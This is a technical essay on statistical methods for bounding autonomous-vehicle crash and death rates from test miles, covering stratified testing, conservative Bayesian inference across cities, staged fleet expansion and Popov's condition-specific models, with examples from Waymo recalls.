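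A Bayesian alternative leads to similar advice on where to put extra tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* estimates the failure probability as Σ p_i/(2 + n_i), which assumes that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. This estimate rises sharply when use moves into a class with few tests, so the method puts extra tests where a change of profile would do most harm. The estimate itself is harder to defend. For the 3,000 tests in the expected proportions, it is 0.0016, higher than the 95% bound of 0.0010. It would keep growing if the engineers divided the same tests into more classes, because the prior gives every new class an even chance of failing in more than half of its uses.

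### What it buys to assume that hard conditions are riskier

The half-and-half bound of 0.54 comes from a vehicle that crashes only in easy conditions. A developer who can rule out such a vehicle can make a stronger claim. The results below are worked out here from Bishop and Povyakalo's setup and don't appear in their paper.

Use h for hard and e for easy, and assume that the hard crash rate is at least k times the easy one. The bound is then the highest value of

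p_e q_e + p_h q_h

subject to

n_e q_e + n_h q_h ≤ L and q_h ≥ k q_e

The pairs of crash rates that meet both conditions form a triangle, and a weighted sum is always highest at a corner. One corner is a vehicle that never crashes at all. Another is a vehicle that crashes only in hard conditions. It has q_e = 0 and q_h = L/n_h, so its crash rate in use is

p_h L / n_h

At the remaining corner, the hard rate is exactly k times the easy one. Putting q_h = k q_e into the budget gives q_e = L/(n_e + k n_h), and the crash rate in use is

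(p_e + k p_h) L / (n_e + k n_h)

The bound is the larger of these two rates. For the half-and-half test, the case where hard conditions are exactly k times as risky gives the larger rate for every k in the table.

| Assumption about hard conditions | Bound per million miles | Chance that a vehicle at the bound has a clean record if it crashes only in easy conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 5% |
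| At least half as risky as easy ones | 0.38 | 12% |
| At least as risky | 0.30 | 19% |
| At least twice as risky | 0.22 | 30% |
| At least 10 times as risky | 0.10 | 56% |
| At least 25 times as risky | 0.08 | 65% |

Assuming that hard conditions are at least as risky as easy ones brings the bound back to 0.30, the same as for proportional testing. The pooled crash rate in testing then can't be lower than the rate in use, so the ordinary 3/N bound on the pooled rate also applies to the rate customers face. If hard conditions are at least 10 times as risky as easy ones, every hard mile without a crash is also evidence about easy miles, and the bound falls to 0.10.

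The same assumption does not lower the bound under proportional testing. With 1 million hard miles and 9 million easy ones, the bound stays at 0.30 for any k, because a vehicle that crashes only in hard conditions satisfies the assumption and reaches 0.30. Claiming the lower bound therefore requires both the assumption and the extra hard miles.

The last column shows what happens when the assumption is false. A developer who assumes k = 10 claims with 95% confidence that the vehicle has at most 0.10 crashes per million miles. But a vehicle with that overall rate whose crashes all happen in easy conditions would have a 56% chance of getting through the test without a crash.

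Assuming k = 10 also gives the developer a perverse incentive to move test miles from easy to hard conditions, because doing so keeps lowering the bound, which reaches 0.06 at 10 million hard miles and no easy ones. The developer would then be making a claim about customers who do 90% of their driving in conditions where the fleet had never driven. Stopping at 9 million hard miles also gives about 0.06, but if the assumption is wrong, the bound rises to 2.7 because the fleet has driven only a million easy miles. The half-and-half test gives 0.54 without any assumption. A developer who relies on k should therefore keep enough easy miles to make a tolerable claim without it, and publish the bounds with and without the assumption.

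### What could justify the assumption

If test vehicles have no crashes in either hard or ordinary conditions, we need other evidence to tell which conditions are riskier, because zero crashes in both is consistent with any ratio between the two crash rates.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) sets out when success in a stressful environment supports a claim about normal use. In one example, testers know that hardware limits make a system more likely to fail on some kinds of demand. They make those kinds a larger share of the test than of normal use, but keep the mix within each kind the same, so the failure rate in the test can't be lower than in use. For a car, the hardware limits might include tyre grip on ice or camera range in fog.

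Salako and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion about software. Experience with previous systems may show that design faults cause more failures in certain kinds of demand. This supports a claim about the average of many systems, but any one system could be an exception, and the algebra above works only if the inequality holds for the particular vehicle under test. Even for hardware, they allow for doubt, because the testers may have changed the mix within a kind of demand or misjudged which kinds are stressful.

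In another of their examples, engineers add an independent safety monitor to a system. The new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed, so it can't be less reliable, however often each situation occurs. Similarly, a car would be at least as reliable in the dry as in the rain if every encounter that makes it crash in the dry also made it crash in the wet. A developer could check this directly by replaying the same encounters in a simulator with and without rain and looking for exceptions. There may well be some, because a car that slows down in rain might avoid a cyclist it would have hit at its normal speed.

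Liu and colleagues rely on a similar ordering in part of their test programme. When another car cuts in, they grade difficulty by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. They set the risk of the easiest grade to zero and do not test it. That assumption is reasonable for the physics of braking, but not for a fault that makes the software miss the other car. They themselves warn that the software can fail during routine driving.

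The vehicle's own minor errors are probably the best evidence on the size of k. Suppose the current software brakes hard 400 times in a million hard miles and 40 times in a million easy ones. The ratio is 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7.2 to 13.8. A careful developer would use 7.2, which gives a bound of 0.12 per million for the half-and-half test. Since the lower limit for k could also be wrong, the guaranteed combined confidence is only 92.5%.

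This calculation assumes that hard braking leads to a crash equally often in both conditions. If one hard-braking event in 1,000 leads to a crash on easy roads but only one in 4,000 does in hard conditions, perhaps because the car is already driving slowly, then k is 2.5 and the bound is 0.20. The developer can compare these proportions in simulation or on a test track. The data must also come from the current software, because fixing faults in hard conditions can reverse the ranking of the two conditions.

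### Why human crash data are not enough

Human crash records are plentiful, but developers who take k from them may get the wrong value for software. The earlier comparison of San Francisco with Los Angeles showed that a place much riskier for human drivers is not necessarily much riskier for software.

A developer who borrows the ratio of hard to easy crash rates from human drivers could understate the bound by more than a third, as Waymo's figures for Phoenix and San Francisco show. An earlier edition of its safety data, covering four cities, gives human benchmarks of 2.04 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.91 in San Francisco, a ratio of 3.9. Waymo's own cars had rates of 0.58 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.5. If San Francisco were the hard stratum in the half-and-half test, the bound would be 0.16 per million miles with k = 3.9 and 0.25 with k = 1.5.

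Independent figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) suggest the opposite. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. The ratio of San Francisco's crash rate to Phoenix's would then be 2.7 times as large for Waymo as for human drivers, whereas Waymo's injury figures make it less than half as large. The two sources count different crashes and use different human benchmarks, and IIHS had only 64 driverless crashes across all the cities, so I wouldn't pick a value of k from either one. But they show that a ratio taken from human drivers could be wrong in either direction.

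The ratio of crash rates in hard and easy conditions can change because software reduces some types of crash more than others. Jang found that the single-vehicle share of driverless crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, and IIHS reports that Waymo has 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. For example, human drivers might have 10 crashes per million miles in hard conditions, 8 of them involving no other vehicle, and 2 in easy conditions, both involving another vehicle. Their ratio would be 5. If software cut single-vehicle crashes by 85% and other crashes by 60%, it would have 2.0 crashes per million miles in hard conditions and 0.8 in easy ones, a ratio of 2.5.

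Sensors can also change the ranking of conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that automated vehicles do comparatively well in rain because radar can detect objects more than 150 metres away in rain or fog, while a human driver may see only about 10 metres. They also suggest that shadows and reflections at dawn and dusk may confuse cameras and other sensors.

Crash records of automated vehicles are more relevant, but only if we also know the mileage in each kind of condition. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Whether this is evidence against k = 10 depends on how much of the driving was ordinary. If ordinary conditions made up 90% of both the miles and the crashes, the crash rate would be the same in ordinary and unusual conditions. If they made up 99% of the miles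 and 90% of the crashes, the rate would be 11 times as high in unusual conditions.

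## Does success in a hard city count as evidence about another city?

It seems natural to infer that a car that can handle San Francisco can also handle Phoenix, but this assumes that the car's failure rate is no higher in the second city than in the first. If the inference were reliable, developers could apply the record from one city to the next and do much less test driving. If the assumption is certain to be true, any upper bound on the failure rate that a test supports in the first city (City A) also holds in the second (City B).

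In practice nobody can be certain of it. An assessor might be 90% or 99% sure, and then has to decide how much weight to give the miles driven in City A. Classical confidence bounds can't account for a belief held with 90% confidence, but conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can.

### Starting from one belief about one city

Zhao and colleagues begin with a single city and an assessor who believes, before the road test, that the vehicle has probability θ of meeting an engineering goal. The goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. This belief might rest on simulation, or on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor doesn't specify how the remaining probability is distributed, so countless priors fit the belief. CBI uses whichever of these priors gives the least confidence, after the test, that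 the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers.

For a record without deaths, this worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the engineering goal and the remaining 1 − θ at a death rate barely above the human one. A vehicle ten times as deadly as human drivers would soon kill someone, so clean miles rule it out quickly, but they take longest to rule out a vehicle that is only slightly deadlier than human drivers. Among vehicles that meet the goal, a clean record gives the least support to one that only just meets it.

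If p is the human death rate and ε is the goal, the assessor's confidence after n miles without a death is

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million death-free miles, and one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. At 50% the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as the 275 million from the classical calculation. At 95% it gives zero, because the assessor was already confident enough before the test.

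The number of miles needed depends much less on how ambitious the safety goal is than on how confident the assessor is that the vehicle meets it. An assessor who is 90% sure that the vehicle is ten times safer than people needs only 76 million miles. A 100-fold improvement would be harder to believe, since Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about a tenth of the human benchmark.

These savings disappear if somebody dies. After one death, the worst prior sets the good vehicle's death rate at the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider physically possible, one death in 10^15 miles, instead of at the goal. A vehicle that good would almost never be involved in a death, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle isn't that good. With 90% prior confidence, their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation.

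A prior that is "conservative" for one question may also be unsafe for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for estimating the expected death rate, for example, gives answers that are too optimistic when used to calculate confidence in a bound. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds a similar problem with coarse records. If a log counts a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed hazards, an attempt to use it cautiously can still produce a dangerously optimistic claim. The formula also treats miles as independent, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubt about this assumption eventually undermines the confidence gained from clean driving.

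### Taking the record to a second city

For two cities, Zhao and colleagues add a second belief. With probability φ, the vehicle's death rate in City B is no higher than in City A. The worst prior now has three points:

- With probability θ + φ − 1, the vehicle exactly meets the goal in both cities.
- With probability 1 − θ, it just misses the human rate in both cities.
- With probability 1 − φ, it is nearly perfect in City A but just misses the human rate in City B.

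Miles without failures in City A make it less likely that the vehicle is bad in both cities. They don't help detect a vehicle that is bad only in City B, because that vehicle would also drive without failures in City A.

The table shows how many miles the vehicle must drive in City B without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident that it matches human drivers there. In each row, the assessor was 90% confident from the start that the vehicle met the goal in City A.

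| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles needed in B with no miles in A | Miles needed in B after 69 million clean miles in A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 72 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues report the results for 100%, 99% and 80%, giving the last as around 170 million. The other figures come from applying their formula. (One sentence of the paper says that the 80% case supports a claim of being 100 times safer than humans, but the claim in all these figures is parity.)

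A doubt of only 1% about the premise adds 19 million miles to the requirement, and at 80% confidence in the premise, City B needs far more miles than City A did. This is because the assessor was 90% sure that the vehicle met the goal in City A but has no separate belief about City B. Even with a clean record in City A, thinking that City B is probably no worse implies only that the vehicle meets the goal there with a probability of at least 70%. The miles in City A reduce the requirement by only 17 million out of 194 million.

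An assessor with independent grounds for being 90% sure about City B could ignore City A's record and drive 69 million miles in City B. Under this theorem, using City A's record is better than starting fresh in City B only if the assessor is more than about 95% confident in the premise.

A change of season in one city raises the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that has driven through autumn and winter without failure and will now drive in spring and summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

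### When a better record in City A counts against City B

In Zhao and colleagues' model, more clean miles in City A eventually raise the number of miles needed in City B. The next table applies their formula to an assessor who is 80% sure of the premise and 90% sure that the vehicle meets its goal in City A.

| Clean miles in A | Miles needed in B if the goal is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed in B if the goal is 10 times safer |
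|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 million | 214 million |
| 100 million | 172 million | 199 million |
| 300 million | 162 million | 208 million |
| 1 billion | 167 million | 284 million |
| 10 billion | 258 million | 1.28 billion |

At first, clean miles in City A are mostly evidence that the vehicle isn't bad in both cities. Once they have practically ruled that out, either the vehicle meets its goal in both cities or it is nearly perfect in City A but bad in City B. An enormous clean record is more likely in the second case, which Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true".

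The effect hardly matters for any existing fleet under the more ambitious goal. Under the modest goal, it begins at about 140 million miles, and by a billion miles the assessor would need fewer miles in City B if there were no record from City A.

This worst case rests on the belief that a vehicle that is extremely good in one place must be inadequate in another. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to that belief, and they agree that experience would not normally support it. But CBI has to allow for it because nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They suggest treating an absurd worst case as a prompt to look for knowledge the assessor left out.

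*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) identifies knowledge that would remove the effect. The assessor must be able to say that, however safe the vehicle turns out to be in City A, it is at least as safe in City B with probability φ. More clean miles in City A then always raise confidence about City B, but never above φ. If φ is 95%, confidence approaches 95% and can go higher only once the vehicle drives in City B. Reaching 99% would take 153 million clean miles in City B, however many the fleet had driven in City A.

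The stronger premise is reasonable when a car gains an extra safety monitor, but it is harder to defend when the car moves to another city. Suppose engineers spend years correcting their maps of City A and fixing each fault that its streets expose. The car could become nearly perfect there without improving much elsewhere, so the worst case that looked absurd is a real risk of testing too long in one place.

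### How sure can anyone be?

Since the results depend so heavily on φ, an assessor needs to justify its value. Salako and colleagues recommend prudent use of historical evidence about similar cases, which here would mean earlier moves between cities. Suppose an operator has opened in ten new cities and the failure rate was no higher in any of them. If we treat the cities as independent draws, the 95% lower bound on the chance that the next city will also be no worse is 74%. Raising that bound to 99% would take about 300 such cities. For deaths, the operator couldn't tell whether most launches had succeeded, because few cities have enough miles to measure a death rate.

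Another option is to compare driving conditions. City B is no worse if each condition is equally risky in both cities and City B has a smaller share of the risky ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reason this way from shares of 14% and 9%, but they give no formula for converting these shares into 90% confidence. The shares also don't show whether the 9% includes a condition that was absent from the 14%.

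Salako and colleagues give an example that closely resembles a change of city. A mass-produced industrial controller has worked well in one setting and is then used in another, with fewer of the inputs that usually cause trouble. They would expect it to be at least as reliable there, but assign a small, non-negligible probability to its being less reliable, "possibly seriously so".

### Differences that difficulty does not rank

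Cities differ in many ways that a single ranking from easy to hard leaves out. A quiet northern suburb is easier to drive in than San Francisco on most days, but when it snows, lane markings disappear, parked cars and snowbanks narrow the streets, and tyres lose their grip. A fleet could drive in San Francisco for decades without meeting these conditions. Markings differ even on dry roads, since raised lane markers are common in warm places but rare where snowploughs would scrape them off. Some cities have trams, which can't swerve and at some stops let passengers off straight into the road. Local driving habits vary too. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting to turn left often go first when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let them.

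Higher speeds can make a city that seems simple more dangerous. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is more than three times as long at 45 mph as at 25 mph. A late reaction that causes no harm on a dense, slow street might be fatal on a wide, fast suburban road.

Flooding in San Antonio exposed a fault of this kind. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater, which washed it into Salado Creek. The car had detected the flooded road and continued at reduced speed, according to Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The road had a 40 mph limit, and the recall documents describe cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The fault appeared only when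 deep water covered a fast road. Waymo had driven more than 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, mostly in Arizona and California, yet the software in 3,791 of its vehicles still had this fault.

School buses in Austin are another example. American drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Georgia. Austin's school district then reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. By January the district had counted about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, where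 the school district, one of the country's largest, told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented traffic violations around its buses.

The contrast between Austin and Los Angeles is suggestive, but we can't compare rates without knowing how often the cars met a stopped bus in each city. A district without cameras on its buses might also miss most violations. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Still, years of driving in California had not led Waymo to fix the problem before it expanded to Texas and Georgia. The December recall may not have fixed it either, since the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining an incident from 12 January.

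### When the test never included a condition

Reweighting can correct for a test with too few snowy miles, but not for a test with none, because there would be no crash rate in snow to weight.

The developer can still work out how bad snow would have to be to break the premise. Suppose the vehicle crashes 3.4 times per million miles in City A. City B has 5% snow, and the developer knows from earlier testing that the vehicle will crash twice per million miles in the other 95% of its driving. If s is the unknown crash rate in snow, City B's rate is

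0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × s = 1.9 + 0.05s

City B is no worse than City A as long as s, the crash rate in snow, is at most 30 per million miles. By the 3/N formula, 100,000 snowy miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that s is within this limit. That is more than the tens of thousands of snowy miles Waymo described in 2025, but a developer could drive that many in one winter.

It is much harder to show that the vehicle matches the human death rate. If it had 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in the rest of City B, it could have up to 12.3 per 100 million in snow and still match the human rate overall. Showing that its rate in snow is no higher than that would take about 24 million snowy miles without a death.

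An operator can also exclude the condition from its service, which reduces the condition's share of use to zero. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads where and when they were more likely to be flooded, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). The claim about City B then covers only the remaining driving. It also depends on good enough forecasts and maps, because a storm can flood a road that the operator expected to stay dry.

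Both approaches work only for conditions that someone has thought of. To find the others, the vehicle has to drive in City B.

### Gradual deployment

A developer can start in City B with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. This allows for the possibility that any assessment made in advance may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) illustrates that possibility with the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models. A bad model would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 flights safely, so after 300 safe flights the risk to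 the next passenger is much lower.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, by the same three researchers (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), turns this idea into a method for expanding fleets. The method assesses the probability that a fleet will have no mishap over a limited period, such as the next year, which is much easier to support than a tiny failure rate for the vehicle's whole life. A mishap is whatever event the assessor wants to predict, such as any accident caused by the self-driving functions.

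In the simplest version of CBI, the assessor has some prior confidence that the vehicle has no faults that could cause a mishap. The assessor then assumes the worst case, in which any faults are rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. The result depends only on that prior confidence and the ratio of future to past driving.

| Future driving, as a multiple of clean past driving | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Time this lasts if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of time so far |
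|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

With 92% prior confidence, two clean months support ten more months for a fleet of constant size. A growing fleet covers the same mileage sooner, which shortens the supported period. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so six times the mileage takes only √6, or 2.45, times as long. After one clean year, the developer can be 95% confident about the next year and a half. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, quadrupling production after five years cuts the period from 7.2 years to 4.5.

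Few people would believe that a robotaxi has no dangerous faults, though Bishop and colleagues think this might be plausible for a simple vehicle in a mine or a factory. For cars on public roads, they instead use the belief that the accident rate is very low, which works as an approximation during early testing. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident of such a rate and wants a 90% chance of no mishap, which allows three times as much future driving as past driving. One car drives for a month, three cars drive the next month, and nine the month after. If there are no mishaps, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

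The method stops working after a mishap, because confidence then falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early testing, where an accident would be alarming, but even a very safe large fleet will eventually have accidents. Software updates also undermine the calculation unless the developer can show that they don't reduce safety. And future driving must resemble past driving, so a summer without mishaps can't support a claim about winter. For the same reason, City A's record can't extend the allowance in City B without a justified premise. Without one, each city needs its own slow start, and a few months of driving with a handful of cars may not include a flood.

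*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a recorded talk, raises the more basic objection that this kind of expansion exposes other road users to undue risk. It applies the objection to reasoning from clean test miles alone, to versions that assume the vehicle is probably perfect, and to phased releases. It proposes basing expansion instead on the safety case, the documented argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe.

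Bishop and colleagues' calculation at least makes the risk explicit, and a regulator could use it to refuse an expansion. But its first step relies on prior confidence that nobody has yet tested on the road. If an assessor claims 92% confidence when the evidence justifies only 70%, the chance of a mishap while driving five times as far as before could be 19% instead of 5%.

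## Should miles from different conditions be modelled together or separately?

The basic CBI calculation uses one failure rate and one count of miles for a whole city. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that a model with a single rate cannot account for a change in driving conditions. Its only inputs are total miles and total accidents. An assessor who uses it gains as much confidence from 500 accident-free miles on a quiet motorway as from 500 in city snow.

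Popov calls this a black-box model and proposes a "white-box" one, with a separate accident rate for each driving condition.

### A rate for each condition, and a share for each

Popov describes the uncertainty about each condition's accident rate with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. Its mean is α/(α + β). After r accidents in N miles, the assessor adds r to α and N − r to β, so α and β work like counts of accidents and accident-free miles already seen.

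Popov models the shares of driving in each condition with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter per condition, a₁, a₂ and so on. The mean share of condition i is aᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and each mile driven in condition i adds 1 to aᵢ.

An assessor could combine the two parts by repeatedly drawing a set of shares from the Dirichlet distribution and a rate for each condition from its Beta distribution, and calculating the weighted rate each time. The distribution of these weighted rates would approximate the assessor's beliefs about the overall accident rate. Popov calculates these beliefs with integrals, but the mean is just the sum of each condition's mean share multiplied by its mean rate.

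### Five hundred clean miles that seem to make the vehicle worse

Popov's invented example has five conditions. Their shares start with a Dirichlet(10, 10, 40, 30, 10) distribution. The first condition has the worst rate, with a Beta(2, 299) distribution. Five cars of the same type then drive 100 miles each without an accident.

| Condition | Mean share before | Mean rate before | Clean miles | Mean rate after | Mean share after |
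|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.64 | 127 | 4.67 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.49 | 123 | 2.16 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.33 | 109 | 1.24 | 24.8% |
| 4 | 30% | 2.00 | 76 | 1.86 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.49 | 65 | 2.15 | 12.5% |
| Overall | | 2.29 | 500 | 2.45 | |

(Rates are accidents per 1,000 miles. They are far higher than any real fleet's, so that 500 miles can make a difference. For condition 1 after the test, the paper prints Beta(2, 326), but 299 + 127 is 426, which also agrees with the mean printed beside it.)

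The mean accident rate falls in every condition, yet the overall mean rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. Popov admits that this looks odd and attributes it to a change in how future miles are expected to be split among the conditions. The cars drove about a quarter of their test miles in condition 1, the worst, and the model treated those miles as evidence about future use. The expected share of condition 1 therefore rose from 10% to about 23%. If the accident rates had stayed the same, the new shares would have raised the overall mean to 3.06. The accident-free miles lowered the rates, which reduced the overall mean to 2.45.

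If the assessor keeps the original shares and updates only the rates, the result is

0.1 × 4.67 + 0.1 × 2.16 + 0.4 × 1.24 + 0.3 × 1.86 + 0.1 × 2.15 = 1.95

So the 500 clean miles improve the estimate by about 15%, as expected. All of the deterioration in Popov's example comes from letting the miles change the shares.

### Chosen miles say nothing about expected use

Whether the shares should change depends on why the cars drove where they did. If the five cars belonged to customers, their miles would be a sample of real use. They would show that customers drive in the worst condition twice as often as expected, so the estimate should get worse. But if a test manager sent the cars to condition 1 to look for faults, the mileage there is no evidence of where customers drive.

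The mistake can also make a vehicle look much safer than it is. The next table applies Popov's starting distributions to 500 clean miles split in different ways.

| Where the 500 clean miles were driven | Overall mean with the original shares | Overall mean if the miles also update the shares |
|---|---|---|
| In the expected proportions | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Popov's mix | 1.95 | 2.45 |
| All in condition 1, the worst | 1.88 | 2.39 |
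| All in condition 3, the best | 2.16 | 1.19 |

A developer who drives only in the easiest condition appears to cut the accident rate almost in half, but the real gain is about 6%. The middle column also gives a better reason to oversample than any in the last column, which is that clean miles in condition 1 lower the estimate most. They do so because the assessor started out both pessimistic and very unsure about that condition. Hard miles had no such extra effect on the confidence bounds for clean records, because those bounds include no prior belief about which condition is the worst.

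With enough test miles, the mistake produces the pooled rate again. Popov's starting shares carry the weight of only 100 miles, so a few million test miles would overwhelm them and the estimated shares would become the test profile. Weighting each condition's crash rate by its share of the test miles gives the pooled rate, total crashes divided by total miles. In the running example, the developer would get 13 crashes per million miles instead of 3.4, despite having modelled each condition separately.

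Popov notes that test driving can differ from use, and warns that a vehicle may get little or no testing in some of the conditions it will later meet. The remedy is in a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), which updates the shares and the rates separately, so they can come from different data. It estimates the shares for each customer's car from that car's trips, and the accident rates from the whole fleet.

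Suppose the five cars above belong to customers. One drove 45 of its 100 miles in condition 3 and 7 in condition 1, while another did roughly the reverse. Using the fleet's accident rates, Popov's method gives a mean of 1.89 accidents per 1,000 miles for the first car and 2.57 for the second, although both are the same model with the same software. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use such figures to warn only the owners whose driving has become too risky, instead of recalling every car.

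Road testers can use the same separation before launch. Test miles update the rates, and the shares come from ride logs, surveys or traffic data. For a new region, Popov suggests estimating the shares from data on human drivers there. The Dirichlet distribution should represent any remaining doubt about the shares, and its parameters should reflect how much usage data the developer has. More test driving should not change those parameters.

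### Is conservative Bayesian inference still conservative?

Popov also uses the 500 clean miles to challenge the claim that CBI is conservative. The table shows the confidence each method gives that the overall accident rate is at or below a given level. The figures for the original shares are approximate and don't appear in the paper.

| Accidents per 1,000 miles, at most | Before the test | One rate for all miles, full prior | CBI | Separate rates, updated shares | Separate rates, original shares |
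|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | about 6% |
| 2 | 41% | 56% | 41% | 36% | about 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 91% | 82% | 76% | about 92% |

At 1 accident per 1,000 miles, CBI gives 2.8% and Popov's separate model gives 2.3%. Popov concludes that CBI does not guarantee a conservative answer. He repeats this conclusion in a later talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026), but describes the gap as small.

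CBI's guarantee is narrower than that conclusion suggests. It covers every prior distribution that fits the assessor's stated belief, but only for a single, fixed accident rate. Here the belief and the claim concern the same level, so the worst-case prior puts the good vehicle's accident rate exactly at that level and the bad one's barely above it. No amount of clean driving could distinguish the two, so the assessor's confidence stays where it started. Within a one-rate model, clean miles can never push confidence below that starting point. Popov's separate model gives lower confidence only because it also changes the mix of driving, which CBI's premises exclude. With the original shares of driving, CBI is more cautious in all three rows.

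(The CBI figures for 2 and 3 accidents are recalculated here. Popov gives 54% and 93%, but these assume that a vehicle meeting the looser targets has only 1 accident per 1,000 miles. The assessor never said so, and it isn't CBI's worst case.)

Popov's criticism still matters to anyone who applies CBI to a fleet whose use is changing, because the developer has to check the mix of conditions separately.

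### Two extremes: unrelated conditions and identical ones

Popov's separate model assumes that the accident rates in different conditions are independent, meaning that learning the rate in one condition would not change the assessor's beliefs about the others. If a fleet drives 10 million miles in the dry without an accident, the estimate for rain does not change.

Independence between conditions is hard to believe for a vehicle that runs the same software in all of them. A fault that makes it misjudge a cyclist's speed may cause crashes in the dry, in rain and at night. Popov accepts this, citing earlier work that argued one fault can show up in several conditions, and calls independence a strong assumption that needs validation.

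Assuming independence can also understate the risk. If one fault can raise the accident rates in all conditions together, the vehicle is more likely to be bad in all of them than it would be if the rates were independent. In Popov's example, the standard deviation of the overall rate before the test is about 0.8 accidents per 1,000 miles with independent rates. If the five rates rose and fell in perfect step, it would be about 1.7, with the same mean.

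Pooling all the miles makes the opposite assumption, that the car has one common rate in every condition, which is rarely justified in stratified road testing. Popov describes pooling as counting each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition at once, and says that the two calculations give identical results. In this example, however, counting all 500 clean miles in full for each of the five conditions would cut the overall mean to 1.31, whereas the one-rate model gives about 2.0.

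Popov suggests modelling the relationship between conditions with copulas, functions that link separate distributions and set how strongly the variables depend on each other. The assessor must specify the strength of each link, and Popov leaves how to do that credibly for future work.

### Letting conditions inform each other

A common compromise is partial pooling, which uses a hierarchical model. The analyst assumes that crash rates in different conditions vary around a common average, and estimates both the average and the variation from the data. The estimate for a condition with many miles stays close to the rate observed there, while the estimate for one with few miles moves most of the way towards the average.

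Suppose a vehicle has driven 10 million miles in each of three conditions: dry days, dry nights and wet days. It crashed 1, 3 and 5 times per million miles in them, so the average is 3. From the spread of these rates, the analyst judges that the average should count for about as much as 1 million miles of direct evidence. A fourth condition, snow, has only 200,000 test miles. The estimate for any condition is then

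(3 + number of crashes) / (1 + millions of miles driven)

| Crashes in 200,000 snowy miles | Snow's own rate per million miles | Partially pooled rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 5.0 |

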